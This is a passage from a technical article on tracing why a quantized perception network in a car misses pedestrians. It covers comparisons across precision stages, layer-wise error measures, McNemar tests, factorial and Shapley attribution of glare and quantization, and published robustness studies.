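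Every version should receive the same input tensor, preferably the one saved from the car. The simulated INT8 version should also use the ranges stored with the car's engine, because a new quantizer calibration would produce a different network. The last version in the sequence should reproduce the score the car recorded. If it doesn't, the engineers haven't yet reproduced the miss and can't use the other versions to explain it.

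Engineers should compare scores as well as decisions. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.35.

| | Training framework | Exported FP32 | FP16 | Simulated INT8 | INT8 on chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at dusk | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Pedestrian by a van | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The detector first misses the pedestrian at dusk in the simulated INT8 stage, where her score also falls the most. It misses the pedestrian by the van only on the chip, but most of the drop in his score happens during export. An engineer who noted only the first stage that missed him would investigate the chip and leave the larger problem in the export unfixed.

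As in a lighting sweep, the control set shows whether a drop is normal. If simulated INT8 typically shifts other pedestrians' scores by 0.03 in either direction, the dusk pedestrian's drop is ordinary rounding error. If it typically shifts them by only 0.005, quantization affects her frame unusually strongly, for example because the software clips an activation. Either conclusion requires a drop larger than the noise floor.

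Even if every FP32 version detects her, quantization may not be the only cause. Her detection score might have stayed above the threshold in INT8 too if the image had been brighter, so engineers still have to test how quantization and lighting interact.

### What normally happens at the upper rungs

Conversion in FP32 should leave nearly every decision unchanged. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common tools: ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. All 34 strict FP32 conversions reproduced every decision of the original network, on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. If a network stops detecting a pedestrian after engineers export it in FP32, they should look for a conversion error before blaming rounding, unless the original network detected the pedestrian by only a tiny margin.

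A build that engineers call FP32 may not be strict FP32, because TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler, allows a reduced-precision format called TF32 by default. TF32 flipped up to 9 of the 7,854 decisions, and FP16 flipped up to 26. FP16 keeps only about three significant digits, so a small change in a score is normal. A collapse in the score suggests that a value exceeded 65,504, the largest number FP16 can represent.

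Engineers should also check that each test ran as intended. In one of Shin's tests, the software listed TensorRT as available but ran the network on the CPU because it couldn't find a library. The only clue was the time per image, which was 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41.

The program that reads a network's output can also cause errors. Rane notes that LiteRT's INT8 version returns integers. If the program treats them as ordinary scores without applying the scale and offset, it reads the wrong values even if the network worked correctly.

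### Errors that look like quantization errors

The INT8 version is often the first to run on the device, where it depends on new code to prepare images. If accuracy drops, developers may blame quantization for an error in that code.

In 2021, Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by introducing them one at a time into phone apps that used 32-bit image classifiers. Using a different resizing method lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points, swapping the red and blue channels by 7 to 19, scaling the pixel values wrongly by up to 20, and turning the picture on its side by 21 to 39. None of these errors involved quantization. The detectors they tested were less sensitive, losing up to 4 points of mAP from swapped colours or wrongly scaled pixel values and only 0.1 from resizing.

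Shin found the same problem on a smaller scale. Changing how the software resized and cropped images lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the 0.12 points lost to quantization. Giving every rung the same input tensor prevents differences in image preparation from being mistaken for effects of quantization or conversion. Running the car's own image preparation separately then shows how much it contributes to the accuracy loss.

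Wrong image preparation can also damage the quantization. If the quantizer was calibrated on pixel values from 0 to 255 but the car supplies values from 0 to 1, the input range is 255 times too wide and the quantization step is 1. Every pixel is then rounded to 0 or 1, and a dark coat disappears against a dark road.

Faulty kernels can also look like quantization errors. Qiu and colleagues found that a quantized image classifier, MobileNet v2, produced useless output with TensorFlow Lite's fast kernels but worked normally with its slow reference kernels. Comparing the error layer by layer, they saw it jump at the second layer and traced this to a bug in the fast kernel for one kind of convolution. MobileNet v3 failed even with the reference kernels, and the same comparison pointed to its average-pooling layers. Retraining either network to tolerate rounding would not have addressed these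 faults.

### From simulation to the chip

The same INT8 model can give different answers on different chips. Shin ran one quantized image classifier, with the same scales, on several processors and compared their answers for 1,000 images. In FP32, every pair that Shin compared agreed on all 1,000. In INT8, two processors that used the same integer kernel also agreed on all 1,000, even though they were on different boards. Pairs with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965.

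The tests covered one unit of each device, so they can't show how much individual chips vary. The results still matter for cars that run a network on two kinds of processor and compare the outputs as a safety check, because the outputs may differ for an object near the threshold even when neither processor is faulty.

Restricting the scales to powers of two reduced agreement when Shin tried it on one pair of processors, even though every chip should be able to apply such scales exactly. Agreement fell from 958 images to 919 with one way of rounding the scales and to 869 with another. The restricted scales made the steps coarser, which increased the differences between the kernels.

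Some chips don't use the developer's ranges. When Shin supplied a quantized classifier to Qualcomm's Hexagon processor, the classifier compiled and ran without an error, but the software ignored the supplied scales and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Qualcomm's own quantizer restored it to 73.5%. Another company's compiler rejected a similar file, which was safer because nobody could install a broken network by accident. Only the final test, on the chip itself, would reveal a failure like Qualcomm's, because simulated INT8 would show normal accuracy.

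### Comparing the layers

If the score drops at simulated INT8, engineers can compare each layer's output with its output in floating point. A common measure is the signal-to-quantization-noise ratio (SQNR), in decibels:

SQNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ y² / Σ (y − ŷ)² )

Here y is a value in floating point and ŷ is the same value after quantization. The typical error is a tenth the size of the typical value at 20 decibels and a hundredth at 40 decibels.

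Suppose a layer outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 2.9, and these activations are quantized to 8 bits. With a range of 0 to 6, the signal-to-quantization-noise ratio (SQNR) is 49 decibels. With a range of 0 to 60, it is 27 decibels. That may still look acceptable, because the root-mean-square error is only about 4% of the root-mean-square activation, but the activation of 0.1 has become zero. Large activations contribute most of the signal power, so a high SQNR for a whole frame can hide the complete loss of a faint object. Engineers should therefore also calculate the SQNR for only the part of the layer's output that corresponds to the missed pedestrian.

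Shin found almost no relation between the SQNR of 21 layers and the accuracy the network lost, with a rank correlation of −0.03. Engineers can use SQNR to choose which layers to check, but a low value doesn't prove that a layer caused a miss.

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Q-PETR*, applied a variant of the measure to PETR, a family of networks that detect objects in 3D from several cameras. They quantized one layer at a time and calculated the SQNR at the network's output. Quantizing the whole network reduced mAP by an average of 58.2% across four versions. The most accurate version in FP32 fell from 40.4 to 11.3, while the least accurate fell from 30.5 to 18.4, so choosing between them by FP32 score would have selected the one that was less accurate after quantization.

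Part of the problem lay in PETR's position encoding, a set of numbers that represents where each part of an image lies in space. The network added these numbers, which ran from about −120 to 120, to image features that ran from about −3 to 3. Quantizing the sum over a single range gives steps of about 0.94, which leaves only seven levels for the image features, so the features of a car, a pedestrian and an empty road could easily be rounded to the same level.

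The other problem was in attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight the network gives each part of the images. It calculates a number for each part and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between them. A difference of 3 makes one weight about 20 times another. The numbers ranged from below −1,000 to above 1,000, so the quantization step was at least 7.8, and rounding could erase a difference of 3.

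Tests of individual parts suggest that quantizing attention reduced accuracy more than quantizing the position encoding. mAP fell from 31.4 to 27.7 when Yu and colleagues quantized only the position encoding, and to 13.8 when they quantized only the inputs to the softmax function. Subtracting the largest input from the others before quantizing, and ignoring any more than 20 below it, removed the loss from quantizing the softmax inputs.

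### Restoring layers one at a time

To test a suspected layer, engineers restore it to FP16 or FP32, leave the rest of the network in INT8, and check whether the network now detects the object it missed. They can also quantize just one layer of an FP32 network.

Fuengfusin and colleagues first quantized each of PointPillars' 23 layers separately and ranked the layers by the resulting mAP. They then restored the worst one, two and three layers to FP16 in an otherwise INT8 network. Testing every possible set of three would have required 1,771 versions of the network. The table shows average precision on objects of moderate difficulty after post-training quantization.

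| Version | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Cars | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 50.6 | 64.9 | 78.5 | 64.6 |
| INT8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 37.0 | 13.1 |
| INT8 with one layer in FP16 | 47.9 | 61.5 | 74.7 | 61.4 |
| INT8 with three layers in FP16 | 50.2 | 63.8 | 77.5 | 63.8 |

The first layer, which turns raw lidar points into features and handles the widest range of values, was the most sensitive to quantization. Restoring only that layer to higher precision recovered almost all the lost accuracy. The INT8 network still detected some cars but hardly any pedestrians or cyclists, so a test that included only cars would have badly understated the loss.

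Other networks have no single sensitive layer. In Shin's tests, DETR scored an mAP of 0.421 in FP32 and 0.240 in INT8. It scored 0.265 with only its convolutional half in INT8, and 0.239 with only its transformer half in INT8. Quantizing either half was enough to cause most of the loss. But an engineer who started from the INT8 network and restored one half at a time to FP32 would recover at most 14% of the loss, and might wrongly conclude that neither half was responsible. Also starting from the FP32 network and quantizing one half at a time avoids this error.

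Restoring a layer can also appear to help when the improvement is not specific to that layer. Rane took decisions that INT8 had flipped and restored one type of operation at a time, such as every addition or every convolution. Restoring a single type never repaired more than 61% of the flips on any network. Rane also measured how many flips disappeared after only recalibrating the quantizer with different sample images. On one network, DeiT, restoring the additions repaired 55% of the flips, but recalibrating repaired 46%, so little of the repair was specific to the additions.

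An engineer investigating a single missed pedestrian needs the same comparison. Suppose returning one layer to FP16 raises the pedestrian's score from 0.34 to 0.36, just above the detection threshold. If four of ten new quantizer calibrations also raise the score above the threshold, restoring that layer is weak evidence that it caused the miss. If none of the ten does, the evidence is much stronger. The engineer should also run the control set, because restoring a layer can introduce new misses. In one of Rane's tests, restoring a single type of operation flipped about half of the decisions that INT8 had left unchanged.

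### Flips that average accuracy hides

Two versions of a network can have the same accuracy and still miss different pedestrians. Comparing their decisions on each object in a two-by-two table shows these differences. The table below uses invented results for 2,000 pedestrians.

| | INT8 finds | INT8 misses |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 finds | 1,872 | 48 |
| FP32 misses | 42 | 38 |

Recall falls only slightly, from 96.0% in FP32 to 95.7% in INT8, but 90 decisions flipped, and the INT8 version misses 48 pedestrians whom the FP32 version found.

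McNemar's test checks whether the losses and gains differ by more than chance would explain. If b is the number of losses and c the number of gains, it calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The result here is 36 / 90 = 0.4, so there is no good evidence that quantization changed recall overall. The test ignores pedestrians on whom both versions agree, and it doesn't measure how many decisions flipped, so a network with 480 losses and 480 gains would score zero. When losses and gains total fewer than about 25, engineers should use an exact binomial test instead. As with recall, many frames of one person don't count as independent pedestrians.

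Losses and gains in different slices can also cancel out in the overall figure. If 30 of the 48 losses but only 5 of the 42 gains occur at night, McNemar's statistic for night is 17.9, so INT8 is clearly worse there. The remaining 18 losses and 37 gains occur by day and give a statistic of 6.6 in INT8's favour.

The same cancellation occurs in real networks. Rane quantized ResNet-50, an image classifier, with ONNX Runtime. The INT8 version corrected 102 of the original's errors but made 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. McNemar's test statistic is 0.67, which is not significant, yet the predicted class changed for 4.07% of the images, including some that both versions classified wrongly.

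Rane built 14 INT8 image classifiers using each tool's standard method. In a statistical test, four of them kept their accuracy within one point of the original. The table shows how often their decisions flipped.

| Network and tool | Flips against the original | Change in accuracy | Flips between two quantizer calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 points | 3.44% |
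| ResNet-50, ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 points | 1.73% |
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 points | 1.60% |
| DeiT, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 points | 4.16% |

The last column compares two INT8 versions that differ only in the 256 sample images used to calibrate the quantizer. They disagreed with each other between about two thirds as often and nearly as often as they disagreed with the original. So if engineers rebuild the INT8 engine with new sample images and it detects the pedestrian again, this variation may be the only reason. Rane compared only two samples per version, so the size of the variation is uncertain.

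### Which objects quantization affects most

Flips tend to occur where the original network's top two choices were close. Rane measured the first choice's lead over the second. For DeiT, 84% of the flips in the version that kept its accuracy were among the tenth of images with the smallest lead. The pattern was weaker in INT8 versions that had lost a lot of accuracy, because these also changed many confident decisions. A confident detection that disappears in INT8 is therefore a reason to look for a badly chosen range or a bug.

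Because of this pattern, engineers can test a conversion with few images. Rane selected the 200 images with the smallest lead before converting anything, and flagged a version if it flipped the decision on any of them. This rule caught all 40 image-classifier versions that flipped at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test. It flagged none of the exact FP32 conversions, but this was almost guaranteed because they flipped no decisions in the full test. For a car's detector, engineers could select pedestrians who score just above the threshold in FP32.

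In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues made a broader claim about which examples compression harms. They compared ordinary image classifiers with quantized ones and with pruned ones, which had some of their weights removed. They trained 30 networks for each setting and looked for images whose most common predicted label changed after compression. They also counted the classes whose recall changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. The results below are for ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes and 50,000 images.

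| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| FP16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| INT8 | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Heavy pruning clearly changed some classes much more than others, but the evidence for quantization is weaker than it appears from the counts. Hooker and colleagues tested each class at the 5% level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance, close to the 58 found for FP16. Converting to FP16 changes very little in a network, yet INT8 affected only 74 more images than FP16, so much of the image count may reflect ordinary differences between sets of trained networks.

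The images affected by pruning were already hard for the uncompressed network, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required a choice between very similar classes. For the other images, both figures were 9%. Some of the apparent harm therefore came from poor labels. Hooker and colleagues also argue that compression weakens a network on rare kinds of example.

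Rane's results support the idea that quantization mostly changes hard cases, but Rane attributes this to thin margins and doesn't test whether rarity matters. The two explanations can overlap on the road, since pedestrians in rare conditions may also tend to have thin margins. Engineers could separate them by comparing pedestrians with similar FP32 scores and checking whether detections of those in rare conditions still flip more often after quantization.

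Quantization can reduce detection accuracy most for small objects. Shin found that quantizing DETR reduced mAP by about 43% overall but by 77% to 85% for small objects. Distant pedestrians are small in the image, so quantization could be the cause of a late detection even if the same network detects pedestrians reliably at close range.

### Effects on tracking

A network can detect an object in every frame and still lose track of which object it is. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (Anderson, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that detects and tracks objects using several fixed cameras, and measured how long it gave an object the same identity without interruption.

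The first experiment reduced the frame rate from three frames per second to one. Detection accuracy hardly changed, falling from 43.0% to 42.4%, but the average unbroken track shortened from 268.5 seconds to 156.6. A test that measured only detection accuracy would have missed almost all of this deterioration.

Lower precision can cause similar problems. Anderson and colleagues got the best balance of speed and accuracy by quantizing only the layers that extract and combine image features. The attention layers were consistently sensitive to low precision, as they were in PETR. Retraining the network with some operations in 8-bit floating point made it faster but could make object identities unstable, so they inspected consecutive frames as well as the detection scores.

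The frame-rate tests used simulated warehouse scenes, where people and robots stay in view for minutes, so the track lengths don't apply to cars. Engineers can still measure track length in a ladder test by running a few seconds of video through each version of the model, with the tracker attached, and recording when each track breaks. The system in the Tempe crash discarded an object's history whenever its class changed. In a system like that, a version that detected the pedestrian in every frame could still fail to predict that she would cross.

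## Separating causes that act together

Some misses happen only when two causes act together. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.47 in FP32 on a frame without glare, which is 0.12 above the threshold of 0.35. Glare from a low sun lowers the score by 0.09, and quantization lowers it by 0.05. The table shows the four combinations of glare and quantization, using these invented numbers.

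| | FP32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| No glare | 0.47, found | 0.42, found |
| Glare | 0.38, found | 0.33, missed |

Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian only when there is glare and the network runs on the INT8 engine. Engineers can run their tests correctly and still reach different conclusions about the cause. One who adds glare to the FP32 network's input will conclude that glare is harmless, and one who quantizes the network on a frame without glare will conclude that quantization is harmless. If they start from the failing combination instead, the first will remove the glare, see the car detect the pedestrian again and blame glare, while the second will restore FP32, get the same result and blame quantization.

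### What "the cause" can mean

A factor usually counts as a cause if the miss would not have happened without it. The detector would have scored the pedestrian 0.42 without glare and 0.38 without quantization, so both are causes. Glare lowered the score more, but that doesn't make it more of a cause of this miss, because removing either one would have prevented it.

The test fails when each factor could cause the miss alone, just as correcting one stage at a time fails when two stages would each lose the pedestrian. Suppose glare lowers the score by 0.13 and quantization lowers it by 0.14. Removing the glare leaves a score of 0.33, and removing the quantization leaves 0.34. Both are still below the detection threshold, so by this test neither factor is a cause.

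Delta debugging, a standard way to narrow down a software failure, can also omit a cause. Shaw and colleagues describe it as repeating a failing test with parts of the input removed, with the aim of keeping only the parts that matter for the failure. In the first example, it would correctly keep both glare and quantization. In the second, removing glare leaves the miss in place, so the method would report only quantization. If it removed quantization first, it would report only glare.

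The answer also depends on what the engineer compares the miss with. If the car detected the pedestrian one frame earlier, before the sun came out from behind a building, then glare explains the difference, because the engine was INT8 in both frames. If last month's FP32 software detected her in the same glare, quantization explains the difference. Two teams that disagree about the cause may be making different comparisons.

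Glare and quantization may not be the largest factors either. If this detector usually gives pedestrians at her distance a score of 0.70 in FP32 without glare, something else lowered her score by 0.23. The cause might be her coat, her pose or an unfamiliar street.

### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

Shapley values average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be added. They can divide the loss in a single score as well as a drop in recall. In the first example, glare lowers the score by 0.09 and quantization lowers it by 0.05 in either order, so those are their Shapley values, and glare accounts for 64% of the loss.

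The result changes if the engineer assigns each cause a share of the miss instead of a share of the score. Neither glare nor quantization causes a miss when added first, so whichever is added second gets all the blame. Averaging the two orders gives each cause half. Both 64% and 50% are correct calculations from the same four scores, so a report that gives a percentage should state whether it is a share of the miss or of the score.

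In one example, glare alone lowers the score by 0.09 and quantization alone lowers it by 0.05. If together they lower it by 0.18 instead of 0.14, the extra 0.04 can't be attributed to either alone. The Shapley rule splits it equally, which attributes 0.11 to glare and 0.07 to quantization. The equal split is a fairness convention and doesn't describe what happens inside the network.

The shares also depend on how the engineer lists the factors. Suppose the glare occurred only because a low sun shone on a dirty windscreen. If the engineer lists sun, dirt and quantization as separate factors, the miss occurs only when all three are present, so each gets a third. Quantization's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing about the car or the scene has changed.

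The shares also depend on the starting point. The calculation above starts from FP32 and no glare. A team that could never run FP32 fast enough in the car might start from FP16 instead, and INT8's share would then differ if FP16 had already lowered the score. The method also needs a result for every combination, including any that engineers can't easily produce. For a single miss, the table of four scores is more useful than the shares and only slightly larger.

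### A factorial test

A factorial test runs every combination of the suspected factors. Let y₀₀ be the score with neither glare nor INT8, y₁₀ the score with glare only, y₀₁ with INT8 only, and y₁₁ with both. Then

main effect of glare = ½ [(y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₀₁)]

interaction = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

The main effect averages the effect of glare at the two precisions. With only two factors, it equals the Shapley value. A negative interaction means that the two factors together cost more than the sum of their separate losses, and a positive one means that they cost less. (Some textbooks divide the interaction by two.)

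In the first example, the interaction is 0.33 − 0.38 − 0.42 + 0.47 = 0, so neither glare nor INT8 increases the other's effect on the score. Each alone leaves the score above the threshold, but together they lower it enough to cause a miss. If the engineer records 1 for found and 0 for missed, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, the largest possible loss for an object that is found without glare or INT8. An interaction in the decisions is therefore no evidence that quantization made the network more sensitive to glare.

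Adding familiar and unfamiliar scenes gives three factors and eight combinations. The table shows invented average scores for two groups of pedestrians.

| Scenes | FP32 | FP32, glare | INT8 | INT8, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

On average, glare lowers the score by 0.11, unfamiliar scenes by 0.10 and INT8 quantization by 0.045. But in familiar scenes, INT8 lowers the score by only 0.02, with or without glare, so its interaction with glare is 0. In unfamiliar scenes, it lowers the score by 0.04 without glare and 0.10 with glare, an interaction of −0.06. A team that tested only familiar scenes would measure the 0.02 drop and approve the INT8 engine.

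An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect. If the four averages in a two-factor test are independent and each has a standard error of 0.01, the main effect also has a standard error of 0.01, but the interaction has one of 0.02, so measuring it equally well takes four times as much data. Testing the same pedestrians under all four combinations helps, because calculating the interaction for each person before averaging cancels out differences between people. Repeat runs should use new quantizer calibrations and, if engineers edited the glare into the images, several versions of the glare.

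Each factor in a factorial test should be a single change, but "INT8" is often a bundle of changes. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes a small detector whose INT8 version produced no detections. At all 8,400 positions where it could have reported an object, the box coordinates were nonzero but the class scores were zero. The paper doesn't establish whether quantizer calibration, image preparation, quantization, an unsupported operation or the program running the network caused this. In such a test, this version would also seem unaffected by glare, because its class scores couldn't fall any lower.

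Anderson and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they tested their tracking network in both INT8 and 8-bit floating point. They prepared the two baselines with different software pipelines, which shifted the scores independently of the 8-bit format, so they warn against comparing absolute scores between the two sets of results. To test the effect of precision, engineers should build both engines with the same toolchain and change only the precision.

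Engineers can change the glare or the numerical precision and test a trained network on the same pedestrian, but they can't make an unfamiliar street familiar to that network. They can instead compare the pedestrian with others of similar size and lighting on familiar streets, or they can change the training data. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) changes the training data. It uses four training sets of 40,000 images each, containing 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 night images, and tests only on night images. The test images are equally dark for every network, so differences between the results reflect familiarity with night rather than darkness itself.

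Quantizing each of those networks would show whether INT8 reduces accuracy at night more when a network was trained on few or no night images. The team would need to train several networks on each set, because two training runs on the same data can also differ. None of these networks would be the one in the car, so the test can support a general explanation but can't confirm what happened in one incident.

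### Noise and INT8 in YOLO12

Karimov and colleagues published enough results to calculate the interaction between image noise and INT8 quantization for five sizes of the YOLO12 detector. Their tables give each version's mAP on clean images and the percentage it loses to noise, which together determine its mAP on noisy images. The table below uses their results for medium noise and INT8 engines calibrated on clean images.

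| Size | FP32, clean | FP32, noise | INT8, clean | INT8, noise | Joint loss compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.405 | 0.165 | 0.333 | 0.131 | 0.038 less |
| Small | 0.476 | 0.252 | 0.411 | 0.215 | 0.028 less |
| Medium | 0.523 | 0.357 | 0.485 | 0.310 | 0.010 more |
| Large | 0.535 | 0.376 | 0.508 | 0.356 | 0.006 less |
| Extra-large | 0.551 | 0.401 | 0.520 | 0.340 | 0.031 more |

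Quantization seems to lessen the effect of noise in the smallest network and worsen it in the largest. In the smallest, noise alone causes a drop of 0.240 and INT8 alone a drop of 0.072, which add up to 0.312, but together they cause a drop of only 0.274. In the largest, the separate drops add up to 0.181, but the joint drop is 0.212.

In relative terms, however, noise reduces the smallest network's mAP by 59.3% in FP32 and 60.6% in INT8, so INT8 makes the effect of noise slightly worse. The relative loss is larger in INT8 at every network size, by between 0.3 percentage points for the large network and 7.5 for the extra-large one.

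The two scales disagree about the smallest network because noise leaves it with so little mAP. If noise had reduced its mAP to zero, INT8 could not have lowered it further, and an absolute comparison would have counted the whole loss that INT8 causes without noise as a benefit. The absolute scale is still the right one for measuring how much performance the car loses. The relative scale is better for testing whether noise removes a larger share of the quantized network's performance than of the unquantized network's. The two scales agree for the extra-large network, which makes the conclusion safer.

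The interaction also depends on the amount of noise. At the low noise setting, it nearly disappears for the smallest network (0.001 less than the sum) and the largest (0.004 more). Blur shows no consistent pattern: the small and medium networks lose a slightly smaller share of their mAP in INT8 than in FP32, and the extra-large one loses a larger share. The study reports a single mAP for each combination, with no measure of variation, so the smaller interactions could easily be due to chance.

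Karimov and colleagues also tried to make the INT8 engines more robust by calibrating the quantizers on a mixture of clean and degraded images, but this gave no consistent benefit. They note an exception for the extra-large network, whose loss to low noise fell from 12.5% to 9.6%. However, these losses are relative to each engine's score on clean images, where the new engine was worse, with an mAP of 0.503 instead of 0.520. Both engines reach about 0.455 under low noise, so the new engine lost less only because it started lower. The two engines also match under medium blur, at about 0.442, and on a mixture of degradations, at about 0.480. The new engine was better only under medium noise, at 0.362 compared with 0.340.

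Under low noise, the large network's loss fell from 18.4% to 12.9% with the new quantizer calibration, but the medium network's rose from 17.2% to 22.0%. In the other degraded conditions, their losses changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. These isolated changes look more like chance or an error in the data than an effect of the method.

### Whether quantization makes networks fragile

People often claim that a quantized network keeps its accuracy on good images and loses it on bad ones, and thin margins are a simple reason to expect this. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared original and quantized networks on 42 test sets with artificial or natural distribution shift. Under artificial shift, the share of inputs on which the two versions disagreed rose by up to 5.28%. As in Rane's tests, the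 disagreements often occurred where the gap between the network's top two choices was small, and this gap identified them better than the other uncertainty measures tested.

If glare moves scores closer to the decision threshold, the same rounding error will flip more decisions, even if the network is no more sensitive to glare in INT8. Engineers can check for this by comparing scores before and after quantization, with and without glare. If INT8 shifts the scores by about 0.03 in both conditions but flips more decisions in glare, the smaller margins explain the difference. If the shift is 0.03 without glare and 0.10 with it, glare and quantization interact inside the network, and it is worth checking for a clipped activation.

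*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) gives the most striking figures for fragility. It tested image classifiers with weights stored in 4 bits (W4) and activations left at higher precision. Quantization lowered DeiT-small's accuracy by 0.9 points on clean ImageNet photographs, from 79.85% to 78.94%, but by 5.6 points under severe contrast loss, from 39.46% to 33.84%. The relative drops were 1.1% and 14.2%, so quantization did more harm under contrast loss on either measure. Under three kinds of severe noise, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 4.3 points.

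Going from 4-bit to 3-bit weights widened the gap between accuracy on clean and corrupted images. DeiT-small's clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 73.6%, while its average accuracy on the contrast test and the three noise tests fell from 29.5% to 12.1%. At 2 bits, the network was useless on both kinds of image.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues selected these as the worst cases, so they show how large the gap can get but are weak evidence of its usual size. The tests also involved classifying whole photographs rather than finding small pedestrians in a street, and they used 4-bit weights, which compress a model more than the INT8 common in cars.

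Another network in the study, ResNet-50, lost only 0.15 points under severe impulse noise and 0.04 points on sketches after training on other styles of picture. But most of ResNet-50 was apparently never quantized, so we can't tell from these results whether 4-bit weights would have harmed it. In the noise test, its file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, roughly what quantizing its final layer alone would save, whereas DeiT-small shrank from 84 to 26 MB. In the sketch test, ResNet-50's file size didn't change.

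*Recti-Q* also proposes adding a small set of extra weights, trained to correct the quantized network's output. These weights recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points that DeiT-small lost under low contrast. But they raised ResNet-50's accuracy under impulse noise by 7.4 points, when quantization had lowered it by only 0.15, so they must do more than undo quantization. The main comparison covers the original network, the quantized one, and the quantized one with extra weights. It omits the original network with extra weights, which would show how much of the gain is related to quantization.

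Other broad comparisons disagree with each other. *RobustMQ* (2023) tested four classifier designs with three quantization methods at four bit widths, and found that quantization made the classifiers more vulnerable to natural corruptions, especially at lower bit widths, but more robust to deliberately misleading images. Brightness changes did the least harm of the 15 corruptions.

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found the opposite for artificial corruptions. They used 16 methods to quantize ten image-text matching networks to 8 bits, and robustness to noise, blur and weather improved by 8.9% on average. They argue that rounding masks the network's weakest signals, which carry fine detail, so the network relies more on overall shapes, which noise disturbs less. Losing this detail would also explain why the quantized networks did slightly worse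 on natural shifts such as changes of style. With simple post-training quantization, the networks also depended more on misleading backgrounds, such as snow behind a wolf.

Bouguerra and colleagues included only quantized networks that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images, which excluded those that quantization had damaged badly. Half of their methods also retrained the network, so the improvement doesn't come from rounding alone. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that quantization makes networks fragile. The YOLO12 results don't support such a rule either, since INT8 consistently increased the damage from noise only on the relative scale, and sometimes by very little. A more defensible claim is that some networks lose more to quantization on degraded images, particularly below 8 bits. An investigator has to test whether this is true of the inference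 engine in a particular car.

### Driving detectors at night and in bad weather

Most of this evidence comes from artificially corrupted images or ordinary photographs. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for comparing car computers, cites results for two driving networks, BEVFormer and the end-to-end UniAD, on the nuScenes dataset. Both kept between 99% and 99.9% of their FP32 accuracy with a mixture of INT8 and FP16, so the benchmark requires entries to keep at least 99%.

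That is reassuring about the average, but nuScenes contains far more day scenes than night scenes. Suppose night scenes supply a tenth of the pedestrians in a test, and a network has the same recall by day and at night before quantization. If quantization removed a tenth of its night-time recall and none of its daytime recall, the network would still keep 99% of its overall recall.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested the effects of real darkness and weather, but not of quantization. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by up to 62.9% at night. Averaged over the four conditions, even the least robust detector, DETR, kept 69% of its clear-weather score, so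 the drops in the other conditions must have been much smaller.

In Mahin and colleagues' comparison, the dataset changes along with the weather, and with it the streets, cameras and labelling, so the design does not isolate the effect of the environment as they say it does. A clear daytime test set from ACDC would have separated the effect of the weather from that of the dataset. The night figure also depends on a small number of buses and trucks, because it weights four classes equally and the 487 night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

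Neither study tests numerical precision in combination with real darkness. A team with labelled recordings from its own cars could do so by running the saved INT8 engine and an FP32 version of the same network on pedestrians recorded by day and at night. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 pedestrians in each condition.

| | Missed in FP32 | Missed in INT8 | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
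| Day | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Night | 100 | 150 | 50 |

INT8 increases the number of missed pedestrians by 50% both by day and at night, so in relative terms it is no more fragile at night. However, it adds more than three times as many misses at night as by day. The number of added misses matters more for pedestrian safety, but because the relative increase is the same, an engineer looking for a weakness specific to INT8 in the dark may not find one.

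## Choosing a fix and checking that it works

A team that knows which factors contributed to a miss can usually think of several changes that would have prevented it. To choose one, the team needs to know how often similar misses happen and in what conditions. It then has to check that the change prevents those misses too, without causing new ones.

### Searching the fleet for similar events

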